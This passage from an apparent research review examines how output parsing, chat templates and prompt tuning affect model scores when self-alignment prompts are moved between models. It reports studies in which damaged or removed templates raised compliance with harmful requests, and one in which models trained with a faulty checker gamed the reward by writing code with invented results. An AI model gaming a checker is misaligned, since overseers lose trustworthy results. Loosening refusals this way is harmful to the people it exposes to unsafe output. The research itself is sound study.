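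Across all models, tasks and formats, a ten-point rise in the share of answers that the scoring program could read went with a rise of about eight points in accuracy. This is partly because unreadable answers count as wrong. Mehta also capped outputs at 24 tokens, which leaves no room for a preamble or reasoning, so the share of unreadable answers is probably higher than in ordinary use. The experiment still supports the objection that much of the apparent loss of ability in these models is a mismatch between their output and what the program can read.

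However, an answer that the parser can't read may also be wrong. Llama-3 70B put more than 60% of its mathematics answers in the wrong form, but recovering all of them would have added only 29 points, so fewer than half were right. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026), researchers made the parser more lenient and then read the remaining parse failures from one experiment by hand. Almost all were real failures in which the model got stuck in a loop, listing properties that an object lacked until it ran out of space.

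Scoring programs also sometimes record an answer when the output contains none. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) describes a prompt that told models to put the answer in a box and showed ANSWER as a placeholder. Some outputs repeated the placeholder, and the program recorded it as the model's answer, so a count of parse failures would miss these cases.

### Losses that remain after better scoring

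Lee and colleagues measured how much format requests lower models' scores. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the average loss was 10.1 points when a rule-based program graded the answers. They noticed that the program was rejecting correct answers in unfamiliar markup and switched to a judge model, which reduced the measured loss to 6.6 points. About a third of the apparent loss had therefore come from the scoring.

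Another of their tests makes unreadable output an unlikely explanation for the rest. Software that blocks any token that would break the requested format raised the share of valid outputs from 56% to 92%, averaged over six open-weight models. Accuracy did not improve; it was 57.3% without the software and 55.7% with it, compared with 61.5% when the models answered freely. The accuracy figures count correct answers even when their format is invalid.

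The writing results are closer to self-alignment, because a revision is also free text with no single correct answer. When Qwen3-8B had to write in LaTeX, a judge model scored its writing 13.7 points lower. When Lee and colleagues stripped out the markup and had the judge score the plain text, the loss was still 10.1 points. On the reasoning tasks, GPT-5 nano, the oldest of the four closed models, was the only one of them to lose accuracy on average when no software constrained the output. It lost about five points.

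Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, questions whether newer closed models are immune. Fan used a long JSON form with fields for restating the problem, listing known values, planning, solving and checking. Because long instructions might lower accuracy by themselves, Fan also tested a prompt that asked for the same content in ordinary prose. The table shows accuracy on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark.

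| Model | Short request to think step by step | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Fan reports no parse failures, but this does not rule out scoring as the cause, because the program takes the last number in the text when it cannot read the JSON. It therefore finds an "answer" even in a response that stops halfway. Nearly half of Haiku 4.5's JSON responses hit the limit of 2,048 tokens, and almost all of those counted as wrong. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, accuracy recovered to 84.0%, so most of the loss came from long responses being cut off. GPT-4o-mini never reached the limit, and raising it barely helped, so its loss looks like a real decline in reasoning.

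Lee and colleagues found no loss for Haiku 4.5 with JSON. The two results are compatible because Lee and colleagues used a form with only two fields, for the reasoning and the answer, and allowed 8,192 tokens. Haiku 4.5 also scored 90.3% with a similarly short form in Fan's tests. The size of the form seems to matter more than the use of JSON. A critique prompt that asks for a severity, a category, a quotation and a suggested correction is closer to the long form.

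The evidence on stronger models is more limited. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 competition problems, but the difference is not statistically significant. Sonnet 4.6 looks unaffected in the table, but when Fan later repeated a run with the long form, Sonnet scored 60% and then 63%, against 93% in the original batch. Fan attributes this to changes on the provider's servers, since the other Sonnet results held steady. That may be correct, but Sonnet's robustness is still less certain than it appears from the table.

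Format can also change answers to requests that have no right or wrong answer. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) repeated open requests, such as "Name a tree", and asked for the reply in a data format such as JSON. The answers became more conventional. Their average surprisal, which is higher for rarer answers, fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. The change was individually clear in only six of the 44 models and was largest in the models with the most distinctive answers.

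### What a scoring error does in a pipeline

Mistakes by the extraction program in a benchmark can distort the score, but they don't change the model. In a self-alignment pipeline, they can drop or damage training examples, as in the case of the neighbour's wifi. The sensitivity that Hua and colleagues call an artifact would then affect the trained model.

This effect is inferred from how the pipeline works, not measured, and its size would depend on how strict the program is. If the program could read 95% of the source model's revisions but only 60% of the target model's, a verbatim port would leave over a third fewer training examples, even if the target's revisions were just as good. The losses would probably be uneven too, since Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that parse failures vary with task type, model size and model family. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) warns that each model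 may have its own preferred output format, so switching models can break existing parsing code, a problem its researchers had met many times when building applications.

Scoring affects the grading step more directly, because Constitutional AI takes its preferences from the probabilities of options A and B. This is likelihood scoring, and it produces the training signal. A judge that would give a steady verdict in writing could still assign unstable probabilities to the two letters. For such a pipeline, Gemma-2's standard deviation of 0.28 is more relevant than its 0.005, although answering science questions is a different task from comparing two replies.

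The nearest measurements come from reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model's correct answers during training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic and deliberately introduced errors into the checking program. One version rejected correct answers that contained a common LaTeX marker. The models learned to avoid the marker and eventually did about as well as models trained with an accurate checker. Accepting wrong answers was more harmful. When the program rewarded any output that contained the word "Certainly", progress stalled at a lower level. When the word was "python", the models began writing code with invented results, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

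These results suggest that storing a bad revision is worse than discarding a good one. But the models recovered from the rejections only because they could change their format and earn the reward. In a pipeline that generates revisions once, filters them and trains on the rest, the model can't adjust its format in response to rejections, so the discarded examples are lost.

Replacing a rigid program with a judge model solves much of the problem for benchmarks but creates another risk in training. According to *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), rule-based checkers for mathematics rarely accept a wrong answer but miss many correct ones. Language models fine-tuned as checkers can be more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but a model in training can learn to exploit their mistakes.

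Developers can also force the model to produce readable output. Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, tested this on self-critique. Qwen3-8B answered questions that required facts from several passages, and after each failure it diagnosed its mistake and tried again, up to five times. In one condition it wrote the diagnosis freely, and in the other, software forced it to choose one of five error types and state a correction, so every diagnosis was readable. Accuracy over 100 questions was 50% with free text and 38% with the forced format, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059).

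In 96 of the 100 first diagnoses in the forced format, the model blamed the formatting of its answer, and on 58 questions it repeated that diagnosis at every attempt. Zhou partly blames a rigid string match in the answer checker, which rejected answers for superficial differences. If so, some of the diagnoses were accurate, but they focused the model on punctuation when many of its answers also had errors of fact or reasoning. In this case, the scoring error affected not only the score but also what the model criticised, and so what it tried to correct.

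## Experiments that vary only the chat template

A developer who moves a critique prompt to another model can keep its separators and worked examples but usually has to change the chat template. To isolate the template's effect, researchers keep the model and the request the same and apply, remove or damage the template. Some change the template only when the model answers, while others change it during training. Apparent contradictions between results often come from confusing the two.

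### Removing the template when a model answers

*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* reports a test in which six instruction-tuned models each answered 200 maths questions with and without their native templates. The prompt's wording stayed the same.

| Model | Without template | With template |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.0% | 20.0% |
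| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.0% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.0% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.0% | 1.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 20.5% | 2.5% |

Accuracy fell on every model, though by only one question for Qwen3-8B and four for Qwen2.5-3B. The large drops are probably weak evidence about mathematical ability, because answers were limited to 50 tokens and counted as wrong without a boxed final answer. A model that started to explain its working ran out of space. The three Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5 models also received a system message with the template.

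A larger comparison in the same paper, on 10,000 questions, supports this reading. With a differently worded prompt inside the template, Qwen3-32B left out the box in 46% of its answers and scored 31.2%. When the researchers wrote the start of the reply, every answer had a box and accuracy rose to 48.8%. Presenting a worked example as an earlier exchange between user and assistant gave 51.4%, against 34.8% for the better of the two prompts without a template. A different program graded the templated answers, so the comparison is not exact. On the model with the largest loss, then, the template helped once the prompt suited it. It hurt accuracy when the researchers wrapped it around an unchanged plain-text prompt, as happens when a prompt is ported verbatim from a base model.

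By contrast, the template tends to help with refusals. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, sent 1,600 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set to three small instruction-tuned models and removed parts of the template. The table shows how often an automatic judge found that the model complied.

| What the model received | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B |
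|---|---|---|---|
| Full template | 12.2% | 11.6% | 17.7% |
| No start-of-text or end-of-turn tokens | 16.4% | 15.7% | 32.4% |
| No role markers | 22.3% | 17.8% | 48.8% |
| Plain instruction layout, no template | 35.4% | 17.8% | 33.9% |
| The request alone | 35.7% | 14.5% | 32.1% |

Every change to the template made the models more compliant. For Gemma and Qwen, removing only the role markers increased compliance more than removing the whole template, and a careless conversion is more likely to damage a template than to drop it. In a self-alignment pipeline, this damage could make the method seem more effective than it is on a model with an intact template, because more of the first answers would be harmful and the critique would have more to correct.

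The template also changes how models describe themselves. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) put questions such as "What does it feel like to be you?" to eight instruction-tuned models of up to nine billion parameters. A judge model found disclaimers like "I'm just an AI" in 53% of replies with the template and 36% without it. Claims of experience, such as "I feel", appeared in 1% of replies with the template and 15% without it. The matching base models, which had no template, used disclaimers in 12% of replies. By these figures, instruction tuning added 24 percentage points to the disclaimer rate and the template added another 17.

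In three of the models, Maczan restored the disclaimers without a template by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations. This suggests that the template triggers a manner of speaking the weights already contain. A pipeline could pass this manner on to a model trained on its revisions, since revisions written inside the template would contain more disclaimers than those written without it.

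Changing the chat template sometimes changes models' scores without changing how the models compare. In *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026), instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models followed a reference ordering more closely than the base models did, with or without the template. However, the template made the margins of the 3B and 7B instruction-tuned models much larger. This might not affect a judge that only has to name the better answer. Constitutional AI's grader supplies probabilities, so a larger margin would alter the training signal even if the preferred answer stayed the same. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found an even smaller effect in *LLM DNA*, which uses models' replies to detect which models are related. Dropping the template improved accuracy by one to three points, less than the variation between their runs.

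### Training in one template and testing in another

Self-alignment usually ends with training, and the template used in training may differ from the one used later with users. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested such a mismatch on the 2023 model Llama-2-7b-chat. They trained it on GSM8K, a harmless set of primary-school maths problems, and checked whether it still refused harmful requests. Earlier work had shown that even harmless training data can weaken refusals.

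The experiments used five templates. Two were plain text: a minimal layout, and the layout of Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model. The other three wrapped the request in Llama 2's instruction markers. One had the markers alone, one put the Alpaca text between them, and one added Meta's recommended safety prompt, an instruction to be helpful, respectful, honest and safe. Because the templates differ in wording as well as in special markers, only some pairs come close to isolating the chat template. One such pair is the minimal layout with and without the markers. When each version was trained and tested in the same layout, the two scored about the same in maths (33.4% with markers, 33.0% without), but the version with markers gave harmful answers to 11.0% of harmful requests, and the version without them to 40.1%.

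Lyu and colleagues trained a separate model with each of five templates and tested every model with all five. The table shows the three templates with markers. Each cell gives maths accuracy, followed by the share of 400 direct harmful requests for which GPT-4 gave the model's answer the worst of five harm ratings. The figures for trained models are averages over three training runs.

| Training template | Tested with markers only | Tested with markers and Alpaca text | Tested with markers and safety prompt |
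|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 20.3% / 2.8% | 20.6% / 4.8% | 6.5% / 0.0% |
| Markers only | 33.4% / 11.0% | 24.7% / 20.5% | 30.0% / 1.1% |
| Markers and Alpaca text | 15.6% / 8.1% | 33.1% / 46.4% | 21.8% / 1.0% |
| Markers and safety prompt | 31.6% / 6.8% | 31.0% / 18.9% | 33.5% / 18.1% |

In each test column, the model trained in the matching template was the best at maths and also the most harmful. The models seem to have learned a habit of answering that was strongest in the format they were trained in. Using a mismatched template to reduce harm can also lower maths scores, however. A model trained with the Alpaca text and tested with the markers only did worse at maths than the untrained model, and one trained in plain Alpaca text and tested in the minimal plain layout scored 6.1%, down from 15.3% before training.

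Surprisingly, the last column shows that a model trained and tested with the safety prompt gave harmful answers to more of the requests (18.1%) than a model trained and tested without one (11.0%). Using the safety prompt only in the test lowered the rate to 1.1%, but also lowered the maths score by 3.5 points. Lyu and colleagues recommend this combination and call it "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing".

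One plausible explanation is that the safety prompt starts as a cue for caution, but training with it in front of thousands of maths problems that the model should simply answer turns it into a cue for answering. Leaving the prompt out of training would then preserve its original effect. Using a different safety prompt in the test did not undo the damage, so what the model unlearned was not tied to one exact wording. The researchers say they do not yet understand the mechanism well.

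The pattern held for GPT-3.5 Turbo. After training on the same problems, it gave harmful answers to 27.0% of requests with the safety prompt in both training and testing, and to 4.5% with the prompt only in testing. The pattern also held for Mistral 7B and for Llama trained on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset, where the corresponding figures were 21.5% and 2.5%. All of these models are now several generations old.

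In an experiment closer to self-alignment, Lyu and colleagues added 2,483 harmful questions with safe answers to the maths problems in the training data. The model then gave almost no harmful answers to direct requests with any of the templates. The template still mattered for requests that did not resemble the safe examples. They wrote 100 requests that open like a maths problem and end by asking for a post that encourages something dangerous, such as drunk driving. The model complied with 12% of these when the safety prompt was used in both training and testing, and with 4% when it was used only in testing.

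Constitutional AI already leaves the principle out of its training pairs. A developer could, by analogy with these results, put the principles back as a system prompt when the model is in use. The analogy is loose because the Llama experiments mostly concern training that weakens safety by accident, whereas training on revised answers is meant to strengthen it.

### The same pattern in later models

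Budathoki and colleagues' main experiment tests part of this on models from 2024. They used knowledge distillation, in which a small student model learns from both reference answers and the probabilities that a larger teacher model gives to each token. The training data were ordinary instructions, formatted for both teacher and student in the model's own chat template in one condition and in a plain layout in the other. All tests used the chat template. The table gives compliance with harmful requests on SORRY-Bench (another set of unsafe instructions) and a usefulness score based on overlap with reference answers.

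| Student | Harmful compliance: before / plain / chat | Usefulness: before / plain / chat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% / 27.4% / 30.9% | 19.8 / 24.8 / 29.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.0% / 19.2% / 51.4% | 22.4 / 23.6 / 30.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 36.3% / 34.9% / 41.0% | 22.5 / 24.0 / 29.0 |

As with Llama 2, training with the same template used at test time produced a more useful but less safe model. The experiment did not vary a safety prompt, so it is not evidence for or against the advice to leave one out of training.

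Training in a plain layout may simply have less effect, good or bad, on what a model does in its chat template. Budathoki and colleagues reject this explanation, but some of their own measurements fit it. They located the direction in each model's activations that separates harmful from harmless requests. Plain training left this direction almost unchanged (a cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.99 with the original, where 1 means identical), while training in the template shifted it considerably (0.53 to 0.75). They measured the activations on prompts in the chat template, where plain training would be expected to change them least.

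Tests without the template show that plain training also did harm. Under a plain layout, Gemma's compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 19.9% before training to 41.0% after plain training and 71.5% after training in the template. Testing safety only in the chat template would have missed most of plain training's effect on this model.

The researchers also gave the teacher and student different formats, and conclude that the student's template is the main cause of the loss. Their figures are at least as strong evidence that the loss comes from both models using the template. Gemma complied with 51.4% of SORRY-Bench requests when both used it, but only 18.3% when only the student did and 16.9% when only the teacher did. The researchers report no usefulness scores for the mismatched pairs, so the lower rates could mean that those students stayed safe or that they learned very little.

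With half of the examples in the template, Gemma got nearly all of the gain in usefulness (29.6). Its compliance still rose, but to 38.9% instead of 51.4%.

### When training without the template does damage

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught invented facts to instruction-tuned models from four families. They first trained on the bare sentences, which "strongly degraded" the models' ability to follow instructions, though they give no figures. When they instead placed each sentence in a user turn and left the assistant turn unused, the models learned the facts and still answered control questions about as well as before training.

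The template lowered maths accuracy in one experiment and its absence did harm in another, but only the second experiment changed the model's weights. In the maths experiment, leaving the template out of one prompt could not affect how the model handled the next, and the score depended on the model producing a boxed answer within 50 tokens. Davidson and colleagues trained a model on text without any turns and then expected it to take part in a conversation.

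The result with invented facts is harder to reconcile with that of Budathoki and colleagues, whose student models became more useful after training in a plain layout. The results probably differ mainly because the students' plain examples were still instructions followed by responses, while the invented facts were standalone statements. The distillation experiments also trained only a small set of added weights, while the fact experiments updated the whole model. A self-alignment pipeline trains on questions with revised answers, so its data is more like that of the distillation experiments, though its training method isn't always.

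### Data from an empty template

A template can also replace the prompt altogether. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gave Llama 3 Instruct models only the opening of their template, up to the point where a user's message would begin, and the models continued it with a plausible user request. *Magpie* then put each request into the complete template and had the model answer it, which produced a training pair without any seed question or human-written example. This method generated about four million requests. A Llama 3 base model trained on a filtered selection came close to Meta's instruction-tuned version on some tests.

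A prompt that contains only the template's opening for a user message has no wording to re-tune when it is moved to another model, but the new template must be copied correctly. The results then depend on how the target model learned to continue that opening. Many developers train a model only on the assistant's replies, which may leave it with less practice at writing user requests.

### A measure without a task

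Most of the results so far depend on a judge, a scoring program or a word limit, so some of the template's apparent influence could come from the measurement. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points*, avoids this with a measure that has no right answers. The program gives a model two tokens, takes the single most likely next token, drops the oldest one, and repeats:

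x₍ₜ₊₁₎ = the token x with the highest probability p(x | x₍ₜ₋₁₎, xₜ).

Some sequences eventually repeat one token forever, which is called a fixed point. Others cycle or wander. The experiment measures the share of 96 random starting pairs of tokens that end in a fixed point. The program never samples at random, so the same model and starting pair always give the same result. To test a prefix, the program places it before the two tokens at every step.

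On one model, the share was 0.948 with no prefix and zero with the model's nine-token chat template. Nine tokens of ordinary prose gave 1.000, so the template's length did not cause the drop. The start-of-text token alone gave 0.005, but on Falcon3-1B-Base the same kind of token raised the share from 0.214 to 0.906. A nine-token fragment of a table of contents brought the share to almost zero on four models and almost one on two others.

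Vera Zúñiga looked for a rule that would predict the direction. Prefix length, the kind of text and whether the model was instruction-tuned all failed to predict it. Models' tendency to direct much of their attention to the first token matched the direction in two of five models, no better than chance. This left only the particular pairing of prefix and model as an explanation, which agrees with the poor transfer of formats between models and suggests that scoring cannot be the whole explanation.

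This setup is very different from a critique prompt, though. The six models in the main comparison have at most three billion parameters, and they started from random pairs of tokens. The split between models did persist when the pairs came from real text. A more serious limit is that the fixed points disappeared entirely in four of six models and almost entirely in a fifth when the models saw the last 16 tokens instead of the last two. A one-sentence critique request with its template is longer than 16 tokens.

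## Prompts tuned on one model and run on another

Most of the experiments so far used prompts that nobody had tuned for a particular model. To measure how much of the improvement from tuning remains when a prompt is moved to another model, researchers optimise a prompt separately on each of several models and then exchange the prompts. The optimising is usually done by a program that has a language model rewrite the prompt many times and keeps the versions that score best.

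### The transfer gap

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, give the transfer gap a formula. Let A(M, T, p) be the score of model M on task T with prompt p. Let p*ₛ be the best prompt for the source model Mₛ, and p*ₜ the best prompt for the target model Mₜ. The gap is then

Δ(Mₛ → Mₜ, T) = A(Mₜ, T, p*ₛ) − A(Mₜ, T, p*ₜ).

Both terms are scores of the target model, so the formula excludes differences in ability between the models. In the paper's main example, GPT-5 scores 99.39% on the programming test HumanEval with its own best prompt, and Llama-3.1-70B scores 68.70% with the same prompt. Most of that 31-point difference is not due to the prompt, because Llama scores only 79.47% with its own best prompt. The transfer gap is 68.70 − 79.47 = −10.77 points, or about 18 of the 164 problems. In the other direction, GPT-5 scores 96.95% with Llama's prompt, a gap of −2.44 points, or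 four problems.

Nobody knows a model's true best prompt, so in practice p* is the best one a search has found. Wang and colleagues searched with 50 HumanEval questions and the benchmark's own correctness test, and they do not say that they excluded those questions from the 164 they scored. Any overlap would favour each model's own prompt and make the gap look larger. But overlap probably explains little of the gap here, because a prompt their method wrote for Llama without using any HumanEval questions scored 79.88%, slightly more than the prompt tuned on those questions.

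More importantly, the paper also gives 68.70% as Llama's score with the default prompt, which a person wrote for general use. The search moves on to the next question whenever the model solves the current one, so it has few chances to change the prompt for a model as strong as GPT-5. GPT-5's "best" prompt may therefore be the default prompt, or very close to it. If so, the 10.77 points are what Llama loses without a prompt tuned for it, not evidence that tuning for GPT-5 does any harm.

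### How PromptBridge adapts a prompt

PromptBridge also introduces a method, of the same name, for rewriting a prompt to suit a new model without tuning it on the new task. For each of 54 programming practice tasks, the method tunes one prompt for the source model and one for the target model. GPT-5 proposes revisions based on the model's failures. The method scores each revision mainly on how closely the resulting code matches a reference answer, with a smaller weight on checks such as whether the code parses. GPT-5 then summarizes how the target's prompts differ from the source's across all the pairs, and uses that summary to rewrite new prompts for the target model.

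The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B on five programming benchmarks. The source model was GPT-4o, again with its default prompt. The middle column gives results for the prompt GPT-5 rewrote using only the target model's name, with no practice tasks or summary.

| Benchmark | Prompt moved unchanged | Plain GPT-5 rewrite | PromptBridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 68.7% | 78.7% | 79.9% |
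| MBPP | 65.6% | 73.4% | 73.6% |
| APPS | 10.0% | 7.8% | 11.1% |
| xCodeEval | 21.4% | 23.6% | 24.5% |
| CodeContests | 20.2% | 19.8% | 23.8% |

On the two easier benchmarks, the plain rewrite produced at least about nine-tenths of the gain. The summary helped more on CodeContests, but the extra four points there amount to only about six of 156 problems. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the plain rewrite did slightly better on average than PromptBridge.

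Much of the gain therefore seems to come from improving a bare prompt, and less from adapting it from one model to another. For example, the prompt PromptBridge generated for OpenAI's o3 includes instructions to use the exact function names, omit commentary and handle empty inputs carefully, which would be sensible advice for almost any model. The rewriting model's ability also matters. When Qwen3-32B wrote both the summary and the new prompt, Llama's HumanEval score fell to 51.2%, well below its score with the unchanged prompt.

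Wang and colleagues also moved a prompt that they had clearly tuned. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, tuning raised o4-mini's score from 38.6% to 42.2%. On o3, the same tuned prompt scored 33.4%, slightly above the default prompt's 32.0% but 12.6 points below the 46.0% of the version that PromptBridge adapted for o3. The paper reports the difference between 33.4% and 46.0% as a relative gain of 27.39%, but its own formula gives 37.7%.

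### Better than the default, worse than the best

The same pattern appears in a cleaner experiment by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *No Loss, No Gain*, introduces GRACE, a program that revises a prompt using both the questions a model got right and those it got wrong. They tuned prompts on DeepSeek-V3 for five reasoning tasks and ran them on GPT-4.1. They also tuned prompts for GPT-4.1, so all three scores are available for that model. The training, validation and test questions do not overlap.

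| Task | Starting prompt | Prompt tuned on DeepSeek-V3 | Prompt tuned on GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming shapes from drawing code | 43.0% | 52.0% | 94.5% |
| Classifying translation errors | 72.9% | 80.7% | 85.0% |
| Detecting sarcasm | 93.7% | 93.7% | 95.8% |
| Recommending films | 75.0% | 92.1% | 97.1% |
| Reasoning about beliefs | 87.0% | 82.5% | 96.5% |
| Average | 74.3% | 80.2% | 93.8% |

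On GPT-4.1, the moved prompts scored 5.9 points higher than the starting prompts but 13.6 points lower than prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 itself, so whether prompts appear to transfer depends on which baseline you choose. The moved prompts gave about 30% of the improvement that tuning on GPT-4.1 would have.

The average also hides large differences between tasks. The film prompt gave GPT-4.1 more than three-quarters of the available improvement, while the belief prompt made it perform worse than before. The shape-naming task accounts for nearly two-thirds of the total gap. A pipeline with separate prompts for critique, revision and grading could be just as uneven, so if one prompt works well on the new model, that is only weak evidence that the others will.

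Two larger studies that exchanged prompts between models compared the moved prompts only or mainly with the starting prompt, and their results differ. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tuned a system prompt for each of eleven models and gave every prompt to the other ten. The models had to decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers tuned the prompts on one set of questions and tested them on 400 others. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.4% compared with the receiving model's starting prompt, and moving a prompt from one model to another often had a different effect from the reverse move. Most moves changed little, as the models gave the same answer as before to about 90% of the questions.

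Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, moved prompts for solving chess puzzles from each of seven source models to seven other models. Accuracy rose in 31 of the 49 cases, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. The starting prompt may help explain why this result is more favourable. It was a deliberately minimal single sentence asking for the best move, so almost any useful chess advice could improve on it.

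The researchers chose each source prompt by its accuracy on the same 559 test puzzles they used to score the moved prompts. This mainly inflates the source model's own score. It may also raise the moved prompts' scores slightly, because every model got the same puzzles.

The table sets the results side by side.

| Study and target | Moved prompt compared with the target's starting prompt | Moved prompt compared with one tuned or adapted for the target |
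|---|---|---|
| Chlenski and colleagues, eleven models | −1.4% on average | Not given |
| Lesort and colleagues, eight models | Higher in 31 of 49 moves | Higher in only a few cases |
| Shi and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | +5.9 points | −13.6 points |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B on HumanEval | No change | −10.8 points |
| Wang and colleagues, o3 on SWE-bench Verified | +1.4 points | −12.6 points |

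The studies disagree about whether a borrowed prompt beats a default one (middle column), but apart from a few of the chess results, they agree that it usually falls short of a prompt made for the model (last column). Copying a self-alignment prompt verbatim can therefore give better results than using no method, yet those results can still understate what the method could do on the target model.

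### Model size

Earlier work reviewed by Lesort and colleagues suggested that prompts move more safely from small models to large ones than the reverse. The most direct evidence in these studies comes from *PMPO* (2025), in which Zhao, Liu and colleagues tuned a prompt on each of five open models and ran each prompt on the other four. The task, Navigate, is to decide whether a series of movements leads back to the starting point. Each row below is a target model, and each column is the model used to tune the prompt.

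| Target | Qwen2.5-0.5B | DeepSeek-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 58.0% | 56.8% | 46.4% | 50.0% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek-1.5B | 61.2% | 77.2% | 70.0% | 64.0% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.8% | 79.2% | 80.0% | 85.2% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 94.8% | 89.6% | 96.0% | 95.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 97.2% | 94.8% | 95.2% | 97.2% | 98.0% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that prompts from large models often do worse on small ones, which may struggle with long or complex instructions. For example, DeepSeek-1.5B's accuracy falls from 77.2% with its own prompt to 58.4% with the one from the 32-billion-parameter model. They also say that prompts consistently work best on the model that produced them, but in their table Llama-3.1-8B does five or six points better with the prompts from the two larger Qwen models than with its own.

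A likely reason is that PMPO has each model rewrite its own prompt. The Llama model has 8 billion parameters, and a larger model may write clearer instructions. GRACE and PromptBridge avoid this problem by having one strong model write the prompts for every target model.

The target model matters more than whether the prompt moves to a smaller or larger model. Averaged over the table, moving to a smaller model lowers the score by 4.9 points, and moving to a larger one lowers it by 4.6. Qwen2.5-32B never loses more than 3.2 points with a prompt tuned on another model, while DeepSeek-1.5B always loses at least 7.2. Qwen2.5-32B loses little because its score is close to perfect with any of the five prompts. GPT-5 is also close to a perfect score on HumanEval, which may be why Llama's prompt lowers its score so little.

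These figures come from one task and one prompt per model, and the test probably included some questions used for tuning. The researchers say they set aside a fifth of the questions for tuning, which should have left 200 for the test. But every score in the table is a multiple of 0.4%, which fits a test on all 250 Navigate questions, not 200. If the tuning questions were scored too, each model's own prompt had a small advantage.

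Prompts can also lose performance when moved between models of the same family. Wang and colleagues exchanged prompts between large and small versions of Llama and of Qwen and found relative losses of up to 50–70% on xCodeEval. The losses are less serious than those percentages suggest, because Llama-3.1-8B solves only about a tenth of the 106 problems with any prompt, and solving a handful fewer would produce a drop that large.

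### Length and content

Shortening a prompt does not make it portable, though long prompts may be hard for small models to follow. In the chess study, the prompts that helped Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite most averaged 930 characters, compared with 2,100 to 3,600 for the best prompts for several other models. They raised Flash Lite's accuracy by 7.6 points, the largest gain in the study. But when Lesort and colleagues tried one of these prompts on the seven other models, it lowered accuracy on five of them.

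The prompt tuned on Jev 1.13, by contrast, improved all seven, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. Jev is an unusual source because it only picks a move from a list of legal moves and writes no text, so instructions about how to lay out an answer cannot raise its score. A prompt can only help Jev by helping it choose a move, and that kind of help is more likely to be useful to other models.

The composition of the prompts supports the same conclusion. The best prompts for Flash Lite were 78% examples by length. Jev did best on average with an optimiser called GEPA, whose prompts consist largely of written chess advice. Advice may therefore transfer better than examples, although a comparison of two source models with very different designs cannot establish this. Examples could lower accuracy even when the prompt stayed on the same model. An optimiser that only adds solved puzzles to the prompt lowered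 the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Luna from 31.7% to 23.2%, even though Luna had solved those puzzles itself.

Jev's prompt also raised DeepSeek V4 Pro to 17.6%, above the 16.3% that DeepSeek averaged with its own best optimiser. This positive transfer gap would be impossible if the search had found the best possible prompt for DeepSeek. Part of the difference comes from comparing one hand-picked prompt with an average over three.

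Results from GRACE also suggest that general instructions transfer better than narrow ones. When its revisions stop helping, GRACE compresses the prompt by removing repetition and replacing rules about particular cases with broader ones. On GPT-4.1, its prompts kept 35% of the gain they had produced on DeepSeek-V3, while prompts from PromptAgent, a method without this step, kept 20%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the shares were 43% and 18%. The two methods differ in other ways too, but the result is consistent with narrow rules mostly correcting the source model's own mistakes.

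Deleting text from a prompt until it stops working also shows which parts a model needs. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) applies this method to a few-shot prompt for turning programming requests into logical formulas. A program removes a piece of the prompt, checks whether the model still produces the same formulas, and restores the piece if they change. Across six models, an average of 65% of the characters in the examples could be removed. The models mostly needed the labels, the listed constraints and the formulas, but not much of the ordinary prose.

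Whether such a shortened prompt works elsewhere depends on both models. Alfageeh and colleagues report that some models yield shortened prompts that other models can still use, and that some models can use the shortened prompts from most others, however much text the program has removed. This suggests testing a prompt on the target model, since no general measure of length or quality shows whether it will work there. The experiment was narrow, however, with one original prompt and two test cases.

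### Separating the task from the interface

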